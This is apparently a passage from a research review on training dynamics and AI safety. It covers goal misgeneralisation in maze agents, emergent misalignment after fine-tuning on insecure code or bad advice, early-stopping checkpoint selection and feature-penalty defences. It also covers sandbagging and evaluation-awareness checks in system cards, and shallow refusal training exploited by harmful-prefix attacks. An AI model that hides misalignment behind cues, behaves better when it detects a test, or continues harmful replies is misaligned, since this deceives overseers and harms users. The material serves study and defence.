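With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first came close to ridge regression and then moved to the specialised solution, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. A developer who wanted the general method would have done better to stop these runs early. With only a few rules, the networks specialised directly, and with 362 or more, they stayed with ridge regression until training ended.

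The trade-off explains much of this pattern. As the number of rules grows, the specialised solution becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the finished networks and found that the specialised solution's λ rose with the number of rules. It overtook ridge regression's λ at about the point where the networks began to pass through the general solution. But the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules, and the researchers suspect that the networks had only partly learned the specialised solution. They also had to estimate λ for the two solutions from separate networks trained on different numbers of rules, because λ is not defined for a mathematical formula outside a network.

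The results at 362 rules and above, where the networks did not adopt the specialised solution, are harder to explain. That solution always has a slightly lower loss, so a Bayesian learner would eventually adopt it however many rules there were. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons, including too little training, limited capacity, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. They could not tell which was right.

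*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, uses a similar trade-off to model a transformer's predictions. It treats them as a weighted average of the predictions of a memorising method and a general one, with weights that shift during training according to each method's loss and complexity. This weighted average closely predicted the transformers' outputs without any measurements from inside the network. The result supports the idea of a trade-off, but does not show that λ is the right measure of complexity.

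### Goals that differ only in rare cases

In reinforcement learning, the simple solution can be to pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation means an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. It can happen when another goal, called a proxy goal, leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in nearly all training situations.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy goal. The training tolerance is how far the agent's average reward may fall short of the best possible. The paper proved that if the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than this tolerance, an agent can meet the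 tolerance while fully pursuing the proxy. For example, rewards run from 0 to 1, so if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average.

The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist, but ordinary training did produce such agents in the experiments. After 200 million steps, agents still went for the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish, having the cheese elsewhere in about 1% of mazes was enough to stop agents from pursuing the dish instead.

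Longer training helped somewhat. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish environment to 1,500 million steps. When 0.1% of the mazes separated the cheese from the dish, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1,500 million steps did not fix the problem. This roughly matches the switch-point formula, because a share ten times lower needs more than ten times as much training, and these runs were only 7.5 times as long as the standard ones.

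Some training methods store the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and train on them more often, which raises the share of mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one. Most of these methods did more to prevent goal misgeneralisation in 200 million steps than ordinary training did in 1,500 million.

The input format also affected which goal the agents learned. The standard version encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, ordinary training worked much better with only a small share of mazes that distinguished the two goals. A technical choice unrelated to either goal can therefore affect which one is easier to learn.

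### What a stopped gridworld agent would have learned

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied agents on a simpler version of the corner task, an 11-by-11 grid with no interior walls. They also extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. Here n is the number of episodes, and regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces loss.

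The task depends on the discount rate γ, which reduces the reward by a constant factor for every extra step the mouse takes, and on α, the probability that an episode places the cheese at random. In the main experiment, γ was 0.98 and α was 0.6, so the other 40% of episodes had the cheese in the top-left corner. Random placement also puts it there occasionally, so the total is about 40.5%. A figure caption in the paper gives the share as about a third, which does not match the definition of α.

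The researchers trained 25 agents with these settings. All three policies below appeared in 23 of them. The coefficients are averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Policy, in order of appearance | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on a possible shortest path | 126 (47) |
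| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

Each time an agent changed policy, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Between these changes, the agents behaved much the same for long periods. Elliott and colleagues point out that if the run they show in detail had stopped at checkpoint 2,000, the agent would have been "misaligned", since its designer would presumably have wanted it to seek the cheese. With more training on the same task, the agent learned to seek it.

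The corner-seeking policy lasted even though it often failed. Given the grid's geometry, it reaches only about 29% of randomly placed cheeses, so an agent following it exactly would miss the cheese in more than 40% of training episodes. A shortage of such episodes therefore cannot explain why the policy lasted in this experiment. It may have lasted partly because the agents learn only from moves they make, and a mouse that almost never moves right or down will rarely discover that doing so leads to cheese.

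The sequence also depended on the settings. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents went straight from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. A small change in how much delay reduces the reward can thus remove a stage in which another run might have stopped.

λ also fell gradually during the cheese-seeking stage in every run, although the policy barely changed. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in complexity. This makes it harder to say that one goal is simpler than another, because the answer depends on how the network represents it.

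The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy would earn from the same starting position. This holds in the gridworld, where every move has a predictable result. If a policy is not optimal, as is likely in a run that stops early, researchers also have to check a condition on how much the reward estimates vary.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning applies to reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. A reward model might learn to score longer answers higher because length is simpler to judge than quality. They did not test this, and a preference for length could have other causes, such as raters who favour longer answers.

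### Does gradient descent follow the same trade-off?

Some evidence suggests that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning. In the six-input network, Chen and colleagues found that gradient descent moved between the same kinds of solution that Bayesian learning favours, and each move they observed lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ. They proposed that every such transition in a training run has a Bayesian counterpart. The transformers and the gridworld agents likewise moved toward lower loss and higher estimated λ. *Math for AI safety* also cites a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

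However, the match is incomplete even in the six-input network. The formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. Their gradient descent runs should have had enough data, with 1,000 samples, but they did not see a network go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two solutions may lie far apart or have a region of high loss between them. The switch might still happen, but with a very low probability at each step.

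In theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data reaches the intended solution, because it compares all possible weights at once. Gradient descent makes small changes to one set of weights and can get stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) argues mathematically that gradient descent without noise can stay in a local minimum for ever, while a Bayesian posterior with any noise at all does not. More training may therefore never produce the intended behaviour, even if the data specify it perfectly.

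The result of training can also depend on the order of the data, whereas a posterior does not. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the goal an agent carries into new situations can depend on the order of its training goals. When two successive goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature less. Developers train language models in stages, so order could matter for them too.

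### Complexity or learning speed?

The learning-speed account does not need a posterior, and nothing in Nguyen and Reddy's equations compares the complexity of the two solutions.

The accounts differ on grokking, where a general solution replaces memorising only after a delay. In the usual description, the two solutions fit the training data equally well and the general one is simpler. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. If only the two main terms of the formula mattered, a Bayesian learner would therefore choose the general solution from the start, with no delay. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the smaller terms might explain the delay. The learning-speed account explains the delay more directly, since the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the general solution.

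The trade-off account has the advantage of explaining why the later solution should win at all, without a separate set of equations for every task. The learning-speed account needs something else to explain this, such as weight decay or a small difference in final loss. The two accounts may be connected, because a solution that works over a wide range of weights could be easier for gradient descent to find quickly, but nobody has derived one from the other.

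Both accounts could explain why encoding the dish six times favoured the wrong goal in the dish experiment. The extra copies could strengthen the gradient towards following the dish, or they could let more settings of the weights produce that behaviour.

The accounts differ on what a developer should change. If the trade-off decides the outcome, adding distinguishing cases should make the intended solution appear earlier, in a roughly predictable way. But those cases may have little effect if learning speed decides it, until the network has built the parts it needs to learn from them. During the long plateau in Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiment, for example, adding more of the reshuffled data would probably not have helped much, because every example already required the ability the network was missing.

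## Stopping early to avoid emergent misalignment

The maze and gridworld agents were more likely to pursue the intended goal when they trained for longer. But an earlier checkpoint may be better when narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. How well early stopping works depends on the training data and on how the developer tests the checkpoints.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes the experiment that revealed the problem, which the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example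 by claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, did not have the same effect. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers.

### When the broad misbehaviour appears

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model for one pass through 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, about 40 steps, and saved a checkpoint roughly every five steps. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

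To measure misalignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, the researchers also trained each model on secure code and compared the two:

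misalignment = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

They counted a run as misaligned if this difference was statistically significant, meaning there was less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others became misaligned in one run. The table lists these seven runs. The last safe step is the latest checkpoint without a significant difference.

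| Model and run | Difference at the end of training | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 3.06 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | 2.29 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 1.02 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 1.21 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second run | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
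| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |

The models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last safe step, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. The safe steps in the table are all multiples of four, which doesn't match the stated interval of five, so the spacing of the checkpoints is unclear.

The task here is to write insecure code, so a model makes progress when the security of its code falls:

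task learned = (starting security − current security) / (starting security − final security)

If the security score fell from 90 to 20 over a whole run, a checkpoint with a score of 25 would have learned 93% of the task. The score at the end of the run counts as 100% learned, so the measure can't show what a longer run would have added.

The last safe step varied even between runs of the same model. In two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in random seed, it was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. A developer therefore has to test the checkpoints of every run instead of reusing a safe step from an earlier one.

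Stopping early is impossible when a company offers fine-tuning as a service and returns only the final model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein tried splitting the data into pieces and fine-tuning on one after another, but small pieces had no measurable effect, and with large ones the model skipped the transition. They then lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. GPT-4o still learned 97.7% of the task, and the difference in alignment fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so a different one might work better. As in the small-network equations, a very low learning rate has much the same effect as stopping early.

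The results also suggest that larger models are more at risk. Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the size of the effect correlated with model size (r = 0.67). But this correlation comes from only 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest, which also come from particular model families.

### How to choose a checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein's method of checkpoint selection has four steps:

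1. Fine-tune the model on the bad data, and separately on a clean version of the same data, saving checkpoints at the same steps.
2. Give each pair of checkpoints the same test and compare their scores.
3. Start with the last pair and work backwards until the difference is no longer significant.
4. Measure how much of the task the model has learned at that checkpoint, and decide whether it is enough.

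The first step limits where developers can use the method, because most developers who had a clean version of the data would train on that instead. The method makes more sense when the narrow bad behaviour is useful. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes wrong medical advice to test medical students but has to stay truthful when it marks their answers.

A developer without clean data could compare each checkpoint with the original model, but the difference would include the general damage from fine-tuning, which can be large. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time even after training on secure code.

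The clean data also has to resemble the bad data in other respects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, which seemed to restore its good behaviour almost at once. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the answers. A similar mismatch could distort the comparison between checkpoints.

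Testing takes work because every pair of checkpoints needs its own set of scored answers. Hallucination or changes in the weights might provide an early warning with less work, as a later section discusses.

### What a "safe" checkpoint can hide

This method counts a checkpoint as safe if the test finds no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the difference is small. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended its first run 1.34 points less aligned than its secure-code counterpart, but the run counted as unaffected because the scores varied too much for the difference to be significant. Qwen3-30B-Base counted as misaligned in its second run with a smaller difference of 1.00. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly counted as unaffected in its first run, with a difference of 0.99 and a 5.1% probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

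Rare but serious misbehaviour is even easier to miss. If a model gave one completely misaligned completion per hundred, its average score would fall by at most 0.1 points, while the smallest difference that reached significance at the end of any run was 0.37. A developer could instead decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and require evidence that the true difference is smaller, but this would need many more completions.

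Working backwards from the end adds another problem, because the search can stop at a checkpoint that passed by luck. Suppose the last three checkpoints are all misaligned, and the test detects this 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three passes is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The method would then choose a misaligned checkpoint about half the time. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new prompts would catch most of these mistakes.

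The scores also depend on which model judges the completions. When GPT-4.1-mini scored a sample of 100 completions, its scores differed from Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.3 points on average. This difference matters less when comparing two models, since the same judge scores both, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not repeat the full analysis with a second judge.

#### Different tests give different stopping points

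In the same study, the last safe step depended heavily on the test used. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the alignment test showed no significant difference until after step 36. But on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the last safe step was 3, when the model had learned only 6% of the task. A developer who used only the alignment test would have kept a checkpoint from after the model had become less truthful, which it had been for most of the run.

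Early stopping could not have fixed this, because the model became less truthful as it learned to write insecure code. The same happened in one run of Llama-3.1-70B. In the other 11 runs where truthfulness declined, the models had learned at least 93% of the task by the last safe step. Fifteen runs declined on at least one of the two tests, and only five of them failed both.

Some common safety tests would have missed the problem. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code, so a developer who checked only refusals would have seen little reason to stop. On a deception test, the insecure-code model scored 26.9% and the secure-code model scored 50.0%.

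The measured rate also depends on which questions a test uses. Betley and colleagues' 20% figure comes from eight questions that they picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

#### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A model may also misbehave only in situations that the test leaves out. Schreiber and Goldstein checked for this with system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Some prompts told the model to be evil or malicious, and others mentioned secure or insecure code. They counted a completion as misaligned if it scored 3 or less.

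Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B it mainly kept the misalignment from showing in ordinary conversation. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43% to 48% of the time across the "malicious", "evil" and "insecure" prompts, closer to the fully trained version (52% to 53%) than to the secure-code one (21% to 27%).

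*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of hidden problem with other remedies. After training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code examples, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%.

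The cue can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. The model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also found hidden misalignment in a case that had looked harmless. The original study had found no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The new tests revealed it in GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled those in the training data.

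These experiments did not test early stopping, so they don't show that an early checkpoint has the same weakness. But they do suggest that developers should include test prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data in topic and format, because general questions are most likely to miss this kind of misbehaviour.

### When the task is close to the misbehaviour

Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became broadly misaligned, on average after completing 39% of the improvement in training loss, and one had no safe checkpoint. A developer could not have kept 90% of the improvement and avoided the misalignment in any of the models.

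This is not very surprising. The alignment test includes questions about harm and human safety, so a model that learns to endanger patients is already learning something close to what the test measures. Insecure code is less directly related to those questions, so a model can more easily learn to write it without becoming more broadly misaligned.

Truthfulness was easier to protect. Seven of the 12 models were less truthful by the end of the medical training. The paper reports that early stopping could avoid this in 67% of cases while keeping at least 90% of the improvement. That figure is four out of six, because it excludes one model that had no safe checkpoint. Including that model lowers the success rate to four out of seven, or 57%.

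Financial advice may present the same difficulty as medical advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They wanted to find a run that had learned the task at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned.

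They did not find one. The largest advantage of this kind shrank as they tested the models on more questions, as it would if it were mostly noise. On this task, a developer who stops early may only be trading some of the skill for less misalignment. Other schedules or training methods might still produce the skill without the misalignment.

### A slow solution or a gradual drift?

Broad misalignment could be one of these slower solutions. A model can produce insecure code because it has learned a narrow habit, or because it has become malicious in general. If the narrow habit is faster to learn and the general disposition later takes over, stopping before then could avoid broad misalignment. But misalignment could also increase from the first step and take time to become large enough for a test to detect.

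Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's data fit a delayed start. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference in alignment ended at 3.06 points. Growth at a constant rate would have made it about 0.6 by step 8, but the measured difference was still close to zero then and rose sharply afterward. In the second Qwen3-235B run, however, steady growth would have produced a difference of only about 0.36 at the last safe step, which the test could easily have missed. A hidden drift would also fit how the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved under adversarial prompts, though the evidence from two models is thin.

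Betley and colleagues tracked the process in more detail in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba. Every 10 training steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, which can reveal changes too small to appear in its sampled replies. The models trained on secure and insecure code changed in similar ways for about 40 steps. After that, the probability of misaligned answers rose steadily in the insecure-code models, and the two groups diverged.

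The two kinds of model had begun to differ on the coding task before step 40, but the insecure-code models kept improving at it afterwards. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would be a simple remedy, because stopping at the divergence would lose part of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein reached a more optimistic conclusion with different models and a less sensitive measure. They also used much larger batches, so step 40 is near the end of their runs but early in Betley and colleagues' runs of about 300 steps. The two groups disagree partly about how much misalignment and lost skill a developer should accept.

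The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* compares emergent misalignment with grokking in two ways. Removing weight decay can delay grokking, but it did not affect the growth of misalignment. When training continued beyond one pass through the data, the probability of misaligned answers levelled off, whereas grokking typically involves improvement over many passes. The researchers concluded that emergent misalignment and grokking are different phenomena. These results are evidence against a slow solution that depends on weight decay, but not against every kind of slow solution, since some of the small networks discussed earlier changed solutions without weight decay.

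A sudden change inside the network would be better evidence of a crossover. Earlier work reported that the added LoRA weights abruptly changed direction at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for this while training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a sudden turn around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. Such signals did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

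These results suggest that misalignment grows gradually in several models and starts late in at least one. The difference affects how much margin a developer should leave when stopping early. If misalignment starts late, the last safe checkpoint may be almost as well aligned as the first. If it has been growing all along, the last safe checkpoint is the closest to failing, so an earlier one would be a better choice.

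### Blocking misalignment during training

Instead of stopping early, a developer could try to prevent broad misalignment while the model keeps learning the task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this by restricting some of the model's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned to give bad financial advice.

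They first compared the original model with a misaligned version to find features whose activity had changed. They then tested whether changing a feature artificially could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned one behave better. This left 20 features. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + strength × penalty

When a feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment, the penalty grows with the square of the change. Features that stay at their original level or move in the opposite direction add no penalty.

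With ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. A weaker penalty gave a better balance, reducing misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code while raising the share of incoherent answers by only 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow task almost as well as before. The largest reductions in the main experiments were about 95%.

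These results show that a model can learn the narrow task without much of the broad misalignment, but they come from one pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the penalty and trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong.

The penalty applied to layer 20 of the model's 32 layers, so the researchers tested whether the later layers had learned to work around it. Misalignment still returned when they froze those layers. In another test, they took a model in which misalignment had returned and, as it wrote each answer, replaced its activity at layer 20 with the original model's. This removed the misalignment, so the cause had to be at or before that layer.

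A new search found other features at layer 20 that could also produce misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training. The best explanation is that the model learned another representation of the same behaviour that the original 20 features did not cover.

This looks more like a slow solution than the original misalignment does. Blocking the easiest route left a slower one, which appeared only with more training. Nguyen and Reddy's account may explain why, since a solution that no longer reduces the loss also stops weakening the gradient towards its competitors. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not measure those gradients, so this is a guess. Testing such a defence after one pass gives evidence only about that stopping point, so a developer should test again if training continues.

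### What developers report about their own checkpoints

AI companies test models partway through training, though often for a different purpose than Schreiber and Goldstein's. Anthropic evaluated several training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). These included versions with safety training, "helpful-only" versions without it, and the final release candidate.

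Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded them and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones, but they found no explicit sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic manually checked cases where scores fell sharply from earlier to later checkpoints. This is sensible, because a sudden drop may reveal something that the final score alone would not show.

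Testing a mixture of snapshots gives a wider view of what the model can do, but it doesn't show when a behaviour appeared. To show that, a developer would have to run the same alignment test on a series of checkpoints from one run and publish the results in order.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also covers earlier versions of the model. *Section 4a*, a summary of its alignment assessment, notes that the most severe incidents during internal testing all involved those earlier versions. The final model was also the best aligned that Anthropic had released by then. This is the opposite of what overtraining on insecure code produces, and it shows that a later checkpoint can be safer. But successive versions of a commercial model can differ in data and training methods as well as training time, so we can't attribute the improvement to longer training alone.

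Choosing between such checkpoints is harder if the model can detect when it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports better results than for Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, but also "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". If some checkpoints detect tests more often than others and behave better when they do, choosing the one with the best score could favour the ability to detect tests over good behaviour in real use.

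## Why short safety fine-tuning changes so little

Safety fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour less than intended, even though fine-tuning on insecure code can change it far more broadly than a developer expects. Safety fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern known as shallow alignment. The training may stop too soon to produce a deeper change, or the data and objective may provide no gradient towards one, in which case a longer run would not help.

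### A refusal in the first few words

Qi and colleagues compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. When given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

To find where in a reply the training had made a difference, the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer written by another model and calculated the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base at each position in that answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

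The researchers also started the base models' replies with a refusal and let the models continue. Without this opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and the shorter "I apologize" lowered both to about 14%. These models had no safety training, so the improvement came from an ordinary pattern in text: a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The safety-trained models almost never gave harmful answers when they wrote the whole reply themselves, but when a reply had already begun harmfully, they continued it more than half the time.

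Later work has found the same pattern in newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Safety behaviour may also depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced it to 50 attention heads in Llama models and another that attributed over 90% of the effect to 5% of the neurons. This differs from concentration at the start of a reply, since a small circuit could still act at every position.

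The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence does not show that later training changes only a model's style. Lyu and colleagues have also revised the idea that safety is a matter of depth. They found that a model can switch to harmful content even after many tokens of a refusal, so protecting even a longer opening is not enough.

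### Why so little gradient remains

An invented example shows how training can meet its objective and still be shallow. Suppose a reply consists of two choices, the opening and everything after it. The base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time. It keeps refusing 98% of the time after a refusal opening, but refuses only 5% of the time after a compliant one.

With the usual loss, the gradient raises the score of the correct choice by 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The table compares an ordinary refusal with a recovery example, where the reply starts with harmful text and then turns into a refusal.

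| Choice | Base model's probability of refusing | Push from an ordinary refusal | Push from a recovery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rest of the reply, after a refusal opening | 98% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rest of the reply, after a compliant opening | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |

The loss on an ordinary refusal is −log 0.10 − log 0.98, or about 2.32, and the opening accounts for 99% of it. Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal opening to 99% and changes nothing else. The loss falls to 0.03, and the share of harmful replies falls from 86% to 3%. Ordinary testing would show a large improvement, but the model would still give harmful content 95% of the time after a compliant opening.

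The change stays shallow for two reasons. The base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well, so the later tokens add little to the loss. The training data also contain no compliant openings, so the loss does not depend on what the model would write after one. Fine-tuning can change that text only indirectly, through weights the model also uses when refusing. Qi and colleagues point out that this gap in the data is natural, because people who write example replies would not normally start with harmful text and then refuse.

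In reinforcement learning, the model's own replies do include some compliant openings, and the grader can penalise what follows. But these openings become rare as training succeeds. In the example, the gradient of expected harm on the choice that follows a compliant opening has size

P(compliant opening) × h × (1 − h)

where h is the probability of harmful content after such an opening. This is about 0.043 at the start and 0.0005 once 99% of openings are refusals. The gradient is 90 times weaker, but it has not disappeared.

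This resembles competition through explained loss, in which a fast solution weakens the gradient towards a slower one by reducing the loss. The comparison is an inference, and neither Qi and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues make it. It fits reinforcement learning better than training on written refusals, where the gradient after a compliant opening is zero from the start rather than being weakened by a fast solution.

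Lyu and colleagues prove a version of the first point, that the later tokens of a refusal have little left to teach. If the base model gives each of those tokens a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than

C√(2ε)

where C is a constant that depends on the network. With ε at 0.02, this is 0.2 × C. But the probabilities they measured in base models levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C itself, which no longer shows that the gradient is small.

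The researchers say these measurements support a weaker version of their claim, and that version is plausible. A refusal can continue in many different words, so a low probability for one word does not mean the model has much to learn. If half the refusals in the data use a certain word at some point and the model already gives it a probability of 0.5, the updates from different examples cancel out on average.

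### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach and colleagues also think that the gradient is concentrated on early tokens, but for different reasons. They argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute the signal, and that early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive gradient from more parts of the loss. They define a way to measure the gradient at each position, but in the main text they support their case with argument rather than with these measurements.

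The first reason is doubtful for transformers, because every position passes through the same number of layers. Both reasons also apply to any text, yet models can learn to refuse 100 tokens into a reply when the training data include examples of this. In the closest measurement, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful answers and found that the loss and gradient were largest for the first few tokens. This is the opposite of safety training, but the result fits the simpler explanation that the gradient is largest where the model's predictions are worst.

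To find where safety training is incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. At the first few positions, they found about 45 in harmful contexts and 30 in benign ones. From position 15 onwards, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of the common base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and ordinary words.

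A base-favoured token is one that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, which means its probability has fallen. Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as preferences that safety training failed to remove, but two identical models would have none. The lower counts at later positions therefore suggest that the model changed less there, which agrees with the KL measurements but does not identify which tokens still need to change. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a safety-trained Llama 3 model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

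The tokens were still useful. While Llama 3.1 8B was writing, the researchers lowered each token's score in proportion to how much more the base model favoured it. This pushed the model further in the direction its training had already taken it. The success rate of attacks that start the model on a harmful reply fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

That method requires running two models at once, so Bach and colleagues developed a way to train the change into the weights, which they call targeted completion:

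total loss = difference from a teacher + strength × penalty on base-favoured tokens

The teacher's scores are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's scores minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the difference between the two. In harmful contexts, the penalty grows with the squared scores of the 100 most strongly base-favoured tokens. Training ran for 20 passes on 330 harmful requests with harmful replies, along with mathematics problems. The table gives the success rates of a stronger attack of the same kind.

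| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

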